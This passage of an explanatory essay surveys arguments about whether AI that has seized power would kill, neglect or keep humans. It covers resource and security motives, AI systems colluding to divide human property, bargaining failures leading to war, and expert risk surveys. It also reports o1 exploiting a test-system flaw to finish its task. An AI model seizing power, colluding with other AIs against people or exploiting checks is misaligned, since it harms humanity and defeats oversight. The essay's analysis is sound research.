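Shares are worth nothing if courts won't recognise them, and courts rely on others to carry out their rulings. Today, human officials, police and soldiers do this, and they have a stake in property rights because they own property and have pensions themselves. If AI did this work, it might have no stake in the rights it enforced.

Mohseni argues that if people lost their leverage, the law could still protect them only if another AI or a constraint inside the AI itself enforced it. In the first case, people would depend on how much the other AI cared about them. He counts the second as a form of alignment. A reader of Hanson's essay similarly asked why anyone who could build robots that value obeying the law would not also give them other good values.

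One answer is to aim for obedience to law, which may be easier to achieve. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues have proposed training AI agents to comply with the law for its own sake. A developer would have to build an AI that refused to break rules courts have spent centuries interpreting, but wouldn't have to define human welfare. Such an AI might also not need the nearly perfect alignment that Mohseni demands, because if it treated theft as forbidden, it would not weigh people's property against its own output, however capable it became.

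Obedience to the law would be most useful in AI police and soldiers, and people would have to secure it while human police and soldiers could still refuse orders. It would protect people only as well as the law did. An AI that obeyed every law would obey a new one abolishing human property, so people would still need the power to stop anyone from passing it.

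## Whether humans who are not needed would be killed, neglected or kept

If people lost both their usefulness and the power to defend their legal rights, their fate would depend on what more powerful parties wanted. An employer that no longer needs a retired accountant has one less reason to look after her, but no new reason to harm her. Each of the four endings therefore requires some cause besides people no longer being needed.

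| Ending | What else would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Killed | A party able to kill people would gain from their deaths, or from something that causes them, and doesn't care enough about people to give up the gain |
| Neglected | Others want the land, energy or food that people need and can outbid them, and nobody provides for them |
| Kept on another's terms | A stronger party wants people alive and also has a reason to control how they live |
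| Prosperous without influence | People keep enough property or support to live well, but those in power won't let them decide anything important |

### Why an indifferent AI might kill people

The best-known argument that humans would be killed concerns an AI that is indifferent to people. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares (2023) gives two main reasons why such an AI would kill them.

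One reason an AI might kill humans is to get resources. Living things contain energy, and the AI would gain by taking it if that yielded more energy than it used. This would be true even if the AI also had the Sun's energy, because it could use both. It could also kill people indirectly by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), which would make the Earth freeze.

The other reason is security, since people who had built one extremely capable AI could build another, which might become a rival. Soares thinks killing them would probably be easier than watching them forever. He also doubts that trade would save them, because an AI that could rearrange matter might turn their atoms into a better trading partner.

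An AI that already controls the Sun would have little reason to burn living things for their energy. Soares recalls that burning the living matter on a square metre of land yields about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on a square metre in a day. By that rough figure, a Dyson sphere would take about a thousandth of a second to collect as much energy as all life on Earth contains. A more serious danger is that the Earth would freeze, because people would then die as a side effect of the AI capturing the Sun's energy, which is far more valuable to it.

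The security motive doesn't necessarily lead to killing. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, notes that an AI might only need to keep people away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. One of Soares's readers adds that even several AI police per person would use few resources compared with keeping that person alive. People guarded this way would survive under the AI's control.

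### Whether a vast surplus would protect people

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes some optimists' claim that a very capable AI would have no use for the Earth because the solar system is so large. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. An AI that left a gap in a Dyson sphere for the Earth would give up that fraction of the Sun's energy, which is equivalent to $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Yudkowsky argues that the AI could easily spare the light but that having so much energy would give it no reason to, just as Arnault's wealth gives him no reason to send $77 to a stranger who asks.

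Yudkowsky adds that an AI that wanted to keep people alive wouldn't need a large solar system to do it. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. On his account, people's survival depends on whether the AI cares about them, not on how many resources it has to spare.

This is correct for an AI that has no interest in people and a use for every bit of sunlight. Yudkowsky expects at least some AI systems to have such a use, because he thinks companies will keep building AI that pursues its tasks more tenaciously. His example is OpenAI's 2024 model o1. In a security test, o1 had to break into software that had failed to start. It found a flaw in the test system, used the flaw to start the software and had the software print the answer. The case shows persistence at an assigned task, but it is weak evidence that an AI would want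 unlimited resources.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Katja Grace, 2022) describes how a very capable AI might lack such ambitions. An AI that tried to make Walmart profitable could plan strategy and forecast sales without trying to manipulate everyone's brains, because nobody had designed it to do that. Companies might prefer this kind of AI, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the firm's success in unforeseen ways. Yudkowsky's argument could hold even if many AI systems were like this, since a single ambitious one could take all the sunlight. But that one would have to overcome the others, which might have reasons to stop it.

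### Whether powerless people would be left alone

In the discussion of his essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Matthew Barnett argues that as people become less important, harming them would become easier for AI systems but less worthwhile. Hunter-gatherers almost never obstruct anyone's plans today, but if they controlled the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to fight them.

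This is a good answer to Soares's point about security, but not to his point about resources, because a powerless group may live on land that others want. Yudkowsky gives the example of Native Americans, whose labour wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land.

Barnett considers a similar objection, that people destroy wild animals' habitats without meaning to harm the animals. He expects humans to fare better because they can negotiate agreements and might enhance their own abilities. He also thinks that even selfish AI systems may adopt a norm of protecting less capable beings, including humans, since each system could one day be weaker than newer ones. But AI systems could instead adopt a norm that protects only older AI systems.

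The AI researcher Steven Byrnes replied that AI systems could all gain by agreeing to take what humans have and divide it among themselves. They might prefer to avoid a fight by offering people a deal, but the deal would get worse as people became weaker. In the end, the AI systems might offer only a painless death to those who didn't resist. Byrnes also thinks that human societies are peaceful largely because nearly everyone wants to follow social norms. If most members of a society obeyed rules only when they benefited from it, its police and judges would be as hard to trust as everyone else.

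Barnett accepts that extortion could happen, but thinks people would still be better off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much wealth. In Mohseni's model, however, the stronger side may take more than the whole gain, so the added wealth doesn't guarantee that people would be better off.

### Whether slight care would be enough

In a reply to Soares, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. Even a very weak preference for people's survival could then outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano notes that people would happily spend far more than that on many causes, such as preserving the environment.

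Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar argument in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks keeping people alive would mainly delay an AI's industrial expansion, probably by less than a month. That delay would lose it less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually control. But an AI that cared only slightly about people might still boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter.

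But giving up even a tiny share of its resources could be a large sacrifice for an AI. Suppose an AI values humanity's survival at 1,000 units and could use the resources people need to make a million units of whatever it wants. If every unit is worth the same to it, it does better by taking those resources, whether they are half of all it has or a trillionth, because its other wealth doesn't change what they could produce. It would spare people only if it valued them at more than a million units, or if it valued additional output less as it grew richer. Most people do value money less as they get richer, which may be why Christiano's comparison seems persuasive. Whether the comparison also applies to an AI depends on whether the AI's goals are insatiable.

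Soares replies that making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He also thinks an AI that cared about something like humans might replace them with a version it preferred, just as people who set out to preserve nature might alter it to end the suffering of wild animals. Christiano answers that minds usually have messy preferences, and that he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that rules out an AI caring a little about people.

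Nobody has evidence about whether AI systems far more capable than people would kill, neglect or keep them, and guesses vary widely. Greenblatt gives about an 85 per cent chance that an AI that had seized power would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. A reader who accepted most of his reasoning put the chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent.

Greenblatt also explains how an AI that cared slightly about people might still fail to protect them. It might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, or so careless that it never acted. If several AI systems were racing one another, any that spent time or resources on people could fall behind. Christiano considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. A delay of a few days could decide a war between AI systems, though it would matter very little to an AI without rivals.

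### How bargaining could end in war

War destroys things that both sides want, so they should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) uses a standard theory of war to explain why humans and AI might fail to find one.

Humans and an AI might disagree about who would win a fight. Suppose they are in conflict over 100 units of resources, and each side would use up 10 units by fighting. Humans think they have a 60 per cent chance of winning everything, so they expect to gain 50 by fighting and won't accept less. The AI puts its chance at 70 per cent, so it won't accept less than 60. No division of 100 units satisfies both. If they agreed that the AI had a 60 per cent chance, humans would accept 30 and the AI 50, which would leave 20 units to bargain over.

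Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and humans and AI may analyse the same information differently. Promises are also hard to believe when one side is rapidly becoming stronger, and this causes the wasteful halts in Mohseni's model.

Goldstein's paper is about AI with broadly human abilities. A reader of its introduction objected that an AI catastrophe would be more like a hurricane, which nobody can negotiate with. The two views may describe different stages of the same process. Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which AI is strong enough to overpower people but still weak enough to want their labour or fear their resistance. A weaker AI couldn't dominate people, and a much stronger one would gain little from doing so.

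Bales doesn't claim that this zone exists, since any AI strong enough to overpower humanity may already have no use for people. Even an AI within the zone might prefer trade to force, because people could retaliate with the help of other AI systems. But if the zone exists, the risk of a deliberate attack could be greatest while people still matter and fall once they don't. This would support Barnett's view, though people would still have to compete with AI for land and energy.

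### Whether powerful AI must disempower people

Bales argues that AI could gain power without people losing any, and that assuming otherwise confuses power over others with the power to do things. If a master gains power over a servant, the servant loses power. But a researcher who develops a cure for cancer may grow rich and so be able to do more, and the patients who recover will also be able to do more. The usual argument that AI systems would seek power is about their ability to achieve their goals, and an increase in that ability doesn't automatically reduce anyone else's.

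AI could still disempower people by taking resources they need or by making the world less habitable. Bales thinks the danger depends largely on how broad the AI's goals are. An AI that has to advise on a share purchase within the next minute needs few resources, but one that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, could use almost any amount. Many systems with modest goals could also cause harm together, as a swarm of locusts can strip a field.

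Bales finds the case for radical disempowerment fairly strong if AI is vastly more capable than people, has very broad goals and pursues power without limit. But he considers the arguments for these assumptions speculative, and he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably. His analysis covers only AI that actively seizes power, not the slower process in which people hand over power because doing so benefits them.

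### When people control the AI

Mohseni points out that if AI systems always obey their owners, everyone else's fate depends on how much the owners care about them. The argument from low cost is more persuasive in this case, because people are known to help strangers and to value additional money less as they get richer.

In a rich enough economy, one generous owner could support everyone, but only if the other owners allowed it. A single hostile owner with a large enough army could kill a great many people. Human owners may have motives that an indifferent AI would lack, such as hatred, revenge or enjoyment of status. They may also fear a revolt, which is why owners in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues choose repression.

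Obedient AI seems less likely to lead to extinction than indifferent AI, because its owners are human and few of them would want everyone else dead. But it may be more likely to leave people living on terms its owners set. An owner who supports a million people can stop paying anyone who protests, and the recipients have nothing to bargain with. Providing for them unconditionally might cost no more, but the owner would give up a useful means of control.

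Grace also points out that people's values differ, even after careful thought. If the values of an AI with its own goals differed from someone's by no more than other people's do, that person would on average be no worse off if the AI determined the future than if those other people did. An AI that obeys its owner is therefore not always safer than one that doesn't, because a lot depends on who the owner is.

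### Whether a comfortable life without influence is a catastrophe

Bales imagines one version of such a life, in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. Sienicki and Sienicki count a permanent loss of influence, like extinction, among the worst outcomes.

One argument against calling this a catastrophe is that most people already have little influence. One vote almost never decides a national election, and most people's happiness depends far more on their health, family and friends than on influence. Barnett says that creating AI agents would be worthwhile for him if it gave him a comfortable retirement. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), he also questions whether preventing human disempowerment should be the main goal. He thinks it would be arbitrary to put human preferences first if AI systems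 had minds as sophisticated as people's. Bales notes that some losses of power might be welcome, such as a cruel dictator's.

Voters acting together can remove a government, even though none of them could do it alone. People without that power would have no way to correct a mistake, and their comfort would last only as long as someone else chose to provide it. Some philosophers also hold that people living under another's unchecked power are dominated even if the other never uses it, so that a slave with a kind master is still not free.

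Soares objects that he cares much more about what happens to the rest of the universe than about whether a few humans survive in a corner of it. One of his readers replied that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed. Soares suspects they would change their minds if they thought about it more.

The argument about correcting mistakes is the most convincing because it applies even to people who don't care about distant galaxies or value freedom for its own sake. Someone who wants only comfort still has a reason to keep some way of getting it back if those in power take it away. This reason would still hold if AI systems had moral status. Bales suggests that if AI systems deserved moral consideration and greatly outnumbered people, it might be fair for them to have most of the influence. But he adds that this would not make it desirable to create such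 a society.

### What experts expect

In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was much higher because a minority gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still uses this survey as its benchmark for researchers' opinions, and reports that the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent.

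These answers can't show which outcome researchers expect, because the question combines extinction with disempowerment. A researcher who was certain people would survive in comfort but without influence could have answered 0 or 100 per cent, depending on whether she thought this was as severe as extinction. The question also set no deadline, and researchers answered it before most of the recent progress in AI. Expertise in building AI also doesn't make someone good at predicting how societies will respond to it.

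Answers also depend heavily on who is asked. At a Harvard event on the subject, the median answer to a similar question was between 40 and 60 per cent, but the attendees were self-selected. Grey and Segerie list individual estimates ranging from under 0.01 per cent, by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist. They warn that people who give such figures don't all mean the same thing by "doom".

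AI models' answers vary much less than researchers' do. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent of answers between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. This agreement adds little evidence, because the models probably learned their answers from human writing, including published surveys.

A few forecasts distinguish human extinction from smaller death tolls. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by AI systems with their own goals would carry about a 25 per cent chance of extinction and would kill about half of all people on average. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back instead of passively letting industrial growth kill them. Both are personal judgements about an unprecedented event, and neither covers a gradual loss of influence.

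The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts about a risk closer to the danger from human owners. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of eight large democracies, a group that includes the United States, Germany and India, will have become authoritarian by 2040. Without assuming rapid progress, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same. The forecast does not cover extinction, but people will eventually be able to check it because it has a date and a fairly clear outcome.
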